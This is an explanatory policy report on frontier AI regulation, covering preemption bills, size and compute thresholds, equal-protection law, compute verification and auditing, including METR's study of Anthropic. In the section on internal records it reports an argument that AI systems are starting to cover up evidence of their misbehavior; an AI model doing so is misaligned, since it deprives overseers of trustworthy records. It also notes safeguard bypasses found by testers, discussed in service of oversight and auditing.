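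The Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that this would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic AI commission said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Two technology trade groups supported the draft.

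The FRONTIER Act would override less state law but has no end date. States could no longer impose their own disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition could probably go ahead. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations of the federal act.

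The replacement would be stronger in one respect. Unlike the three states, it would require Alder to report the theft of its model's weights within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt.

Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before a federal system is ready, neither will protect the public. The FRONTIER Act would leave such a gap. If it became law on March 1, 2027, the states would have to stop enforcing their rules that day. The new Under Secretary would have until August 28 to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish frameworks. If someone stole Alder's weights in April 2027, Alder might not have to report the theft under any American frontier AI law. Congress could fix this with one sentence keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

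ARI would instead let developers satisfy a state rule by complying with federal law, but only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. A developer that reported every incident to the federal government within 72 hours would not need to file again under California's 15-day rule. If New York later required a report within 24 hours, the developer would have to meet that deadline too. Companies would have less certainty than under a single standard, and courts would have to decide which rules were equivalent.

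Anthropic's position on state laws has shifted. Its October draft would override some of them, including California's. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the new rules.

### Where the proposals stand

Congress has passed none of these proposals. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft, and the plans from OpenAI, ARI and Amodei are not bills. Anthropic was still pitching its draft in October. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and the bill's public record showed no further action by September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

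Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits of how developers use AI to build new models.

Democrats will control both houses, but not by enough to pass a strong law over the president's objections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. With 56 Democratic senators, that would take four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House even if every Democrat voted in favor.

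Some critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the plan by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Wiblin expects more from narrow measures that both parties support, and from attaching AI provisions to must-pass bills. Better security for model weights, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting could become law that way while Congress still debates who may stop a model's release.

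## Whether tiers treat developers unequally

Most laws and bills on frontier AI use tiering, which gives developers different duties depending on which thresholds they cross. Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder, the imaginary large laboratory, would have to pay for an auditor and a licensed verifier, while Birch, the small laboratory whose model finds software flaws as well as any other model, would have no duties.

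Critics call tiers unequal for different reasons. Large companies object that officials burden them for their size, though their products may be no more dangerous than a small rival's. Others worry more that the small rival escapes the rules. Some defenders of startups suspect that the biggest developers want regulation because they can afford it and will help write it. Other critics say that a sharp threshold leads companies to stay just below it, and that the rules apply unevenly to foreign and open-weight developers. No change to a threshold could satisfy everyone, since raising it protects startups but lets more small developers of dangerous models escape the rules.

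### A size threshold in the EU's courts

Two 2025 judgments on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, show how EU judges handle these complaints. Under the DSA, a platform counts as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It must then assess and reduce the risks it creates for society, undergo audits and give researchers access to data. In April 2023 the Commission put Amazon's store and Zalando, a German fashion retailer, in this category, and both companies sued.

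Under the test in the EU General Court's Amazon judgment (2025), a law must treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless there is an objective justification for doing otherwise. Judges decide which situations are comparable by looking at the law's aim. Because legislators have broad discretion here, a distinction fails only if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate to that aim.

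*Designation of Amazon as VLOP Was in Line with Fundamental Rights* (Pingen, 2025) explains that Amazon challenged the threshold of 45 million users without disputing that it had passed it. Amazon argued that people sell dangerous and counterfeit goods mainly through small marketplaces, social networks and the darknet, so it was paradoxical to give the extra duties to large marketplaces. The court replied that Amazon itself accepted that people could sell such goods on marketplaces of any size. Even if Amazon had checked its listings well so far, a future failure could expose a large part of the EU's population to illegal content. A large marketplace therefore creates risks on a different scale, whether or not it is safer per sale.

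Amazon also objected that the law treated marketplaces like social networks and left out retailers that sell only their own goods. The court found that large marketplaces could create many of the same risks as social networks. It considered those retailers different because they know what is on their websites, while Amazon's store carries listings from millions of other sellers. The court also noted that Amazon had given no estimate of the cost of changing its computer systems, and said that protecting consumers could justify even significant expense.

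These judgments help anyone defending the EU's AI Act. According to A&L Goodbody's *Amazon v Commission* (2025), the court again rejected the idea that officials must first study whether a particular service creates the risk. The AI Act is more lenient, since a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model is less capable than the Act presumes. Palumbo writes in *What makes a risk “systemic”?* that the AI Act shares the DSA's concept of systemic risk, which the court treats as large-scale risk to society.

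But training compute is less directly tied to harm than the number of users is. More users means more people exposed to the harm the DSA is meant to prevent, whereas training compute measures only the work that went into a model. If Birch's model can break into a hospital's computers, the harm to the hospital is the same however little the model cost to train. The court's reasoning therefore supports the AI Act's use of business users as a sign of impact better than it supports the compute threshold.

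A developer could make a stronger argument from the other half of the test, which concerns treating different situations alike. The AI Act aims its strictest rules at models that match the most advanced ones, yet the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold now covers dozens of models that don't. A developer of one of these could say that the law treats it like OpenAI for no good reason. The Commission would answer that the developer was free to rebut the presumption, and that answer would probably succeed because the test is so lenient.

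### Counting fairly

Zalando's case was mostly about how to count its users. The company sells its own goods and those of other sellers on one website, and only the second activity makes it an online platform. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) reports that more than 83 million people used the site. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The court accepted the larger number because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' products. It also rejected Zalando's claim of unequal treatment.

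Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method leads to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law". The complaint is reasonable, because if one company counts every visitor and its competitor counts only buyers, the more cautious company may be the only one to get the extra duties. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the court replied that any such differences reflected poor compliance by the other companies and did not make the DSA defective. Companies had to choose a reliable method that did not underestimate their users.

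AI developers have weaker grounds for this complaint because the Commission has published rules for counting compute. The rules allow a 30% tolerance, however, so two identical developers could still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A small company with no experience of the rules is also more likely than Alder to miscalculate its compute.

Both judgments have been appealed. Zalando appealed on November 13, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, which concern matters such as the user count, the burden of proof and legal certainty, but not equal treatment. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported that Amazon had appealed too. The Commission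 also appealed the Amazon judgment, although it had won. It argues that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge certain DSA provisions in this way, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission succeeds, a company that receives extra duties may find it harder to challenge the threshold that triggers them.

### Rational-basis review in the United States

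The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts hold Congress to much the same rule under the Fifth. For most economic laws, courts apply rational-basis review, upholding the law if the legislature could have had any legitimate reason for drawing the line where it did. A company challenging the law has to rule out every conceivable reason. The government need not offer evidence or show that legislators actually had such a reason in mind.

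In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a law that exempted from regulation television systems serving buildings with a common owner, but not similar systems serving separately owned buildings. The Court accepted that the exempt systems might tend to be small, so regulating them would cost more than it was worth. California could defend its $500 million revenue threshold in the same way. It could also argue that large developers are more likely to train dangerous models and better able to pay for precautions. It would not have to prove that a developer with $510 million in revenue is more dangerous than one with $490 million.

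Legislatures may also deal with one part of a problem before the rest, so the law's failure to cover Birch would not help Alder in court. Showing that a rule favors established companies would not help a newcomer much either. In New Orleans v. Dukes (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on food carts in the city's French Quarter that exempted vendors who had been there for at least eight years. Some federal appeals courts have since held that protecting a group from competition is not a legitimate reason by itself. In 2013 one of them sided with monks whom Louisiana had barred from selling caskets because they were not licensed funeral directors. Other appeals courts disagree, and an AI safety law has an obvious purpose besides protecting companies from competition.

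Courts are more likely to strike down a size threshold when the law burdens speech. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that exempted the first $100,000 worth a year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. A developer might argue that having to publish a safety framework is compelled speech and that courts should examine more closely why the duty falls on so few companies. A state would reply that the law requires companies to disclose facts about a commercial product, and courts often review such requirements more leniently.

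Treating one company differently without a statute can also violate equal protection. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of her land for a water connection when it asked others for 15 feet. Anthropic might have tried a similar argument in June 2026, when the government ordered it to restrict its models but only asked OpenAI to do so. The case would have been difficult because officials could have cited the jailbreak as a reason for the difference.

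### What $5 million means to companies of different sizes

A legal tier can still be badly designed, and a lot depends on what its duties cost. Suppose that writing a framework, hiring an auditor and employing people to deal with both costs $5 million a year for a company of any size.

| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue if every developer must pay | Share if duties begin above $500 million |
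|---|---|---|
| $30 million (Birch) | 16.7% | Nothing |
| $499 million | 1.0% | Nothing |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without the threshold, Birch would lose a sixth of its revenue. The company with $600 million in revenue is worst off, because it pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the $20 billion developer, while a slightly smaller competitor pays nothing. The $20 billion developer would probably have more models to document, but even if it had to spend $20 million, that would be 0.1% of its revenue, about an eighth of the share the $600 million company pays.

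Testing before release takes time as well as money. Alder can go on selling its existing models while a new one waits for approval. A startup with a single product might have nothing to sell in the meantime, so a month's delay could hurt it more than the auditor's bill.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over the rules or officials meant to restrain them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

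David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, has made this charge against AI companies most prominently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a plan for an organization that would test and approve models before release, which he said Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that waiting for approval would let China win.

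When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called in September for the industry to slow down, Sacks replied that their two companies were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the companies did not need outside evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

The queue is a good argument against making every developer wait for approval, but a much weaker one against the current laws, none of which requires approval. The thresholds would also be a poor way for large developers to crush small competitors, because the three state laws give smaller companies only basic duties, if any, and Anthropic's own proposal would exempt most startups.

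A Townhall column complains that Amodei's September essay called for audits but didn't mention product liability. The column argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a startup cannot, whereas liability depends on what a product does and would cost Anthropic money. Amodei's November plan does keep companies liable. But liability is limited by what a company can pay. If Birch's model caused $1 billion in damage, a court could order Birch to pay, but with $30 million in revenue it would go bankrupt long before it had fully compensated the victims. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the small developers that the thresholds miss.

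A subtler objection, and a harder one to answer, is that a law could favor the companies whose existing practices it copies. The blog AI Central notes that the accord the six companies signed with Trump in September says its measures may make sense to codify in law over time. Each company already has safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. If Congress made those arrangements mandatory, the signatories would comply from the first day, while a growing competitor would have to build them from scratch. AI Central also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has publicly described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

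This could happen without anyone plotting it, because legislators naturally copy existing practices. It could also produce rules that are too weak, since a large developer that helps write the standards has more to gain from lenient ones for itself than from strict ones for companies a hundredth of its size. The motives of Amodei and Altman are probably impossible to establish and matter little anyway, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer. It is more useful to look at who has to comply, what compliance costs them and who helped write the rules.

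### The framework that small developers couldn't read

By that standard, the Trump administration's review process deserves some suspicion. In August 2026 the White House previewed the framework for Executive Order 14409 to selected technology companies but did not publish it. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations. In early September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to enforce its Freedom of Information Act request for the document.

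Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 organizations sent to Trump on September 9, asks him to publish the framework. The signatories include groups that usually want less regulation, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and groups that usually want more, such as Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. The letter argues that secrecy puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

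*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same point. A company that has seen the framework can plan a model's release around it, prepare the right documents and ask officials about anything unclear. Birch can do none of this, although the framework may well apply to it, since the government selects models by their capabilities, not their developer's revenue. The framework excludes open-weight models, so their developers have no review to prepare for, but they cannot read the exclusion to see how far it extends. A company that publishes the weights of one version and sells a stronger version through its own servers would want to know whether it is exempt.

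The letter accepts that officials may withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, and they have good reason to keep the cyber tests secret. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the timetable, the list of responsible officials or how a company can dispute a finding. It is an especially poor reason for sharing these with only the largest companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares the matter to banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation.

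### French companies with 49 employees

Thresholds can also change how companies behave. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor laws apply once a company has 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and report its labor contracts to the government every month. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes much more expensive.

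Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and based their main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law. France had too many firms with just under 50 employees to fit this pattern, and too few with slightly more. The smooth decline resumed at about 59 employees, but with fewer firms of every larger size than the pattern among small firms would predict.

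The economists used those two features to work out what kind of cost the laws imposed. A one-time cost for crossing the line would create a crowd below it and a gap above it, but only a cost for each employee would also reduce the number of much larger firms. They estimated that the laws had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labor. That figure depends on an assumption about how well large firms use extra workers, and other plausible assumptions gave results from 0.7% to 5.9%. The fixed part of the cost was slightly negative, perhaps because managers learned something useful about their staff from the paperwork. In total, the regulation triggered by hiring the 50th employee cost a firm about a fifth of an average salary.

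Firms with exactly 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. Of these, 12% had the same number of employees the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just under the threshold were unusually productive, which suggests that some capable managers had decided not to grow. The cluster of firms just below 50 was less distinct in a second dataset, so differences in how employers count their workers may affect its apparent size.

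Garicano and colleagues estimate that the laws cost France about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Critics of thresholds should be careful with these numbers. Much of the larger figure comes from unemployment, because French wages do not fall enough to offset the cost of the rules. Nearly all of the smaller figure is the expense of complying, which Garicano and colleagues count as pure waste. With flexible wages, the loss from having workers in the wrong firms was only about 0.02% of GDP. The study also does not measure any accidents the safety committees prevented, and preventing accidents is the purpose of a frontier AI law.

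In France, small firms benefited because they hired workers at lower wages and did not have to comply with the rules. Workers lost, as did large firms to a lesser extent. This is the opposite of what we would expect from regulatory capture, though the French laws were not written by or for the country's largest manufacturers.

### Would AI developers stop at the line?

AI developers also have an incentive to stay below a threshold, but the French percentages don't carry over to them. A French manufacturer could stay at 49 employees for years, whereas an AI developer usually wants to grow as fast as it can. If a company keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, the $5 million in compliance costs equals its profit on $25 million of sales, so only a company that would otherwise have between $500 million and $525 million in revenue gains by staying under the threshold. A company that doubles its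 revenue every year would pass through that range in less than a month. The French distortion covered a proportionally much wider range, from 49 to about 59 employees.

A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a run of 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, which is 3% less training. The resulting model would be nearly as good, and at $2 per chip-hour the developer would save about $4 million in computing. If it had no larger model, it would also avoid all the duties of a frontier developer under the three state laws. Alder would not do this, because its competitors train far larger models and it would fall behind. Companies a little behind the frontier would be the most tempted, so a cluster of models just below 10²⁶ would not be a great danger unless officials assumed that every model below the threshold was harmless.

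Nobody can check this with the French method, because it needs data on thousands of firms and there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Outside estimates of their compute are also often too rough to distinguish 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

Some American politicians and companies have attacked the DSA as online censorship. European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle* reports that a Commission spokesperson answered American critics by saying the Zalando judgment confirmed that the rules were non-discriminatory, since they also apply to European platforms. One German retailer on the list is modest evidence of fairness, but a threshold may cover mostly American companies simply because the largest companies are American. The AI Act applies the same 10²⁵ test to the French developer Mistral as to OpenAI.

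The greater inequality is in enforcement. California can fine Alder because Alder has offices, customers and bank accounts there. A laboratory abroad that publishes a model's weights and earns nothing in California could ignore the fine, and anyone in the state could still download the model. Developers at home can fairly complain that they must follow rules their foreign competitors escape. South Korea addresses part of this problem by requiring large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. That works for companies that want Korean customers, but it does little to reach a developer that gives its model away and has neither users nor revenue to count.

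Revenue thresholds also treat open-weight developers oddly. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publish the weights. One earns billions of dollars from advertising, and the other is funded by investors. Under the state laws, the first is a large frontier developer and the second is not, even if the models are identical. Townhall presents Meta as the competitor most exposed to rules based on model size, and says its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Meta has more than enough advertising revenue to qualify as a large developer, but a new company publishing the same model might not qualify.

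The EU's principle that different situations should not receive the same treatment is a sensible guide to regulating open-weight developers. A developer that has published its weights cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it, so it makes little sense to require either. For the same reason, it should have to be more careful before it publishes. This would justify different duties for open-weight developers, but not excluding their models from testing before release, as the White House framework does.

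### Four ways to make tiers fairer

Graduated duties would help companies that have just crossed a threshold. If duties cost $1 million for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the full $5 million only for those above $5 billion, a company with $600 million would spend 0.17% of its revenue on them instead of 0.83%. The FRONTIER Act already does something similar with its two tiers. A smaller jump also gives companies less reason to stay below the line. But each new tier creates another line to argue about, and the lower tier must still include the most important duties. A company that has just passed $500 million could reasonably have an audit every two years, but it should report stolen weights as quickly as Alder does.

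A phase-in period would give a company time to hire people. If the duties began a year after the company with $600 million qualified, and its revenue doubled in that year, the cost would fall to 0.42% of revenue. Illinois gives a developer that first qualifies after 2027 only 90 days to hire an auditor. But AI developers can release several models in a year, and a model is no less dangerous because its developer is new to the rules. Lawmakers should therefore delay audits and detailed paperwork but not incident reports or security.

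The government would lose almost nothing by publishing the criteria. Officials could keep the questions in a cyber test secret while telling every developer which abilities the test covers, how long a review takes and how to challenge the result. They could also invite small and open-weight developers to comment before a rule takes effect. Large companies would still have more lawyers and more meetings with officials, but every developer would be able to read the rules.

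None of these changes would cover Birch, so officials also need the power to designate a small developer whose model is unusually capable, as the Commission can under the AI Act. Designation should bring only the duties that fit the danger, such as testing the model and protecting its weights. Full compliance would cost $5 million, which could put Birch out of business. Even a thorough test, if it costs $1 million, would take over 3% of Birch's revenue, so it would be fairer for the government to pay. Ten such tests a year would cost the government $10 million.

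Designation also lets an official single out a company, which is the kind of unequal treatment that thresholds are supposed to prevent. The official should have to publish the criteria beforehand, tell the company which of them its model met, and let the company respond with evidence. A designation should expire after a year unless the official renews it with reasons, to limit the damage from a mistaken or spiteful one.

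## Checking what developers report

An official who wants to designate Birch, the imaginary small laboratory, needs evidence of what its model can do, and Birch holds most of that evidence. Officials have the same problem with larger developers' compute figures, model reports and safety frameworks. Verification means checking a developer's statements against evidence that the developer doesn't control alone. This is difficult because most of the relevant evidence is on the developer's own computers, and many of the statements are too vague to be proved false.

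### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose Alder, an imaginary large laboratory, announces that its filters stop people from using its model to make a biological weapon. An auditor first has to turn this into a claim that a test could disprove, for example that the filters run on every conversation and block at least 99% of dangerous requests. She and Alder should also agree on what counts as dangerous before the test, because afterwards Alder will be tempted to argue that whatever got through was harmless.

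She then works out what would show the claim to be false. More than one in 100 dangerous requests might get through, which she can test with an ordinary account and Alder's permission. Some conversations might also bypass the filters altogether, and to find those she needs Alder's records of where the filters were running.

She sends 1,000 requests that Alder has never seen, and the model answers six. That is a blocking rate of 99.4%, but a filter that let through one in 100 would do at least this well about 13% of the time. She can report that the claim is probably true for requests like hers, on the version she tested. If Alder refused to show her the records, she should add that she doesn't know whether the filters ran everywhere.

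One case shows why the records matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor who tested only the public product during that period could have found the filters working well. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to that document, notes that the company had not noticed the problem earlier.

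### What each kind of access can establish

Auditors can use a model as customers do, test a copy with its safeguards reduced, read internal records and interview staff. The table shows the most an auditor could learn about four common claims from each kind of access.

| Claim | Public interface | Model with safeguards reduced | Internal records | Staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute the developer used | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A total the auditor can recalculate | Which runs the total leaves out, and why |
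| What the model can do | What an ordinary customer can get from it | What someone who got past the safeguards could get from it | Results for early copies and unreleased models | Abilities that staff have noticed in daily use |
| Whether the safeguards work | Whether the auditor's own attacks succeed | How much harm the safeguards have to prevent | Where the safeguards were running, and which past attacks succeeded | Weaknesses that staff know about but have not fixed |
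| Whether the company followed its framework | Whether its published documents contradict one another | Whether the model passes a threshold the company says it doesn't | Who decided what, and when | Whether those involved give the same account |

Claims about what a model can't do are the hardest to verify. If Birch's model breaks into a test computer once, the auditor knows it has that ability, but if it fails 50 times, she may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time to reason. Before she reports that the model lacks the ability, she should test it without safeguards and with a large compute budget, and compare her results with the best ones Birch's own engineers have obtained.

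For safeguards, it is more useful to ask how much work an attack takes than whether one is possible. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems and found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But between two generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours. An auditor can check a claim that an attack takes a skilled team at least five hours, but should expect to disprove a claim that no attack will work.

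An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework mostly needs dates. Suppose a company, Alder, promises outside testing for any model that scores above 60% on its internal biology exam, and its public report gives a score of 58%. Alder's internal records might show that an early copy scored 58% in March and the finished model scored 71% in June, two weeks before release. Outsiders couldn't discover this from the public report, but an auditor with the records could find it in an afternoon, then ask the biology team and the head of safety separately why Alder published the March score.

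Records can also be wrong or incomplete, and AI agents may be able to change them. METR's *Updates* page summarizes an October 2026 article arguing that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, so developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system. Auditors should therefore prefer logs that neither the model nor the team under review can edit.

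### Why compute figures still depend on trust

Compute is the easiest of the four claims to state precisely, but regulators still rely on developers' own reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to confirm that a compute figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Ansari also rates 20 possible hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to being usable.

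The most practical option is to use cloud companies' billing records, which already list the type of chip a customer rented and for how many hours. Birch reports using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which should take about 5.6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilization. If its cloud provider billed it for 9 million chip-hours, Birch could have used as much as 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

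Birch might have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the other 3.4 million hours went on experiments that the European Commission lets developers leave out, or the chips ran at only 25% of their peak speed. An auditor who spotted the discrepancy from the bills could check either explanation against Birch's own records of each computing job.

Information from Birch's cloud provider would not help if Birch had also rented chips from a second provider, and such information is no use for a developer like Alder if Alder trains in its own data centers. Governments could require cloud companies to check who their large customers are and to warn officials when one approaches a threshold. But a customer could still split its work between several companies or countries.

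Electricity meters cover privately owned data centers too. Training the BLOOM model drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, and frontier models need far more. A meter can reveal that a large computer is running, but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are trying to disguise their work.

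The most direct check would be a counter on the chip. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and the owner of the chips may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies started development at the end of 2026, regulators could begin relying on the counters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

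That is too late to help with the laws now in force. It matters most for treaties between rival countries, which would have good reason to distrust each other's paperwork. For domestic laws, cloud bills and job records would catch most careless mistakes. They would also make deliberate lies riskier, because a cloud company's employees would also have to keep quiet or the developer would have to falsify records across several departments.

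### Levels of assurance

An audit report should show how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | What the auditor can support | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as the minimum for frontier AI |
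| AAL-2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions that depend on fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions that rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The audits possible today can't rule out that a company has deceived the auditor in some important way. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in 2025, it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Current audits are better at catching mistakes, overconfidence and poorly supported arguments than at catching fraud.

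Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because studying one model in isolation can lead them to misjudge the risk. Anthropic's contractor chats are an example. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when those conditions change. A finding from a test of Alder's filter would lapse when Alder replaced the filter, even if the next annual audit was months away.

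### Keeping the auditor independent

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before taking certain roles. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions.

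The proposal also calls for alternatives to having the company pay its auditor. Illinois's rule that an auditor's fee can't depend on the result helps, but an auditor who earns half her income from Alder will still worry about losing the contract. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more audits. They also know better than most where developers restrict access.

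METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations, although developers give it free use of their models. It still depends on them for access, which they can withdraw. There is some evidence that this hasn't stopped METR from criticizing them. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample and framing, among other things. Three months later, Anthropic allowed METR to do a much deeper study.

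### METR's study of Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a company's models help it build better models, dangerous capabilities could appear before its safety staff or any government is ready for them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's description of its access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, measures of how much code employees produced, and spending on AI agents. It also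 interviewed about 15 key employees.

The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for the project. Their help probably improved METR's work, but it also meant that Anthropic controlled much of the evidence. METR had much more access than outside evaluators usually get, though it used that access to answer only one question about the company.

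METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3.

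METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but called that figure very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

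With internal access, METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so its figure for acceleration was higher than the 1.7 given in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so an auditor who had stopped earlier might have sincerely reported something different.

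### Anthropic's August report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the real figure could plausibly be above two.

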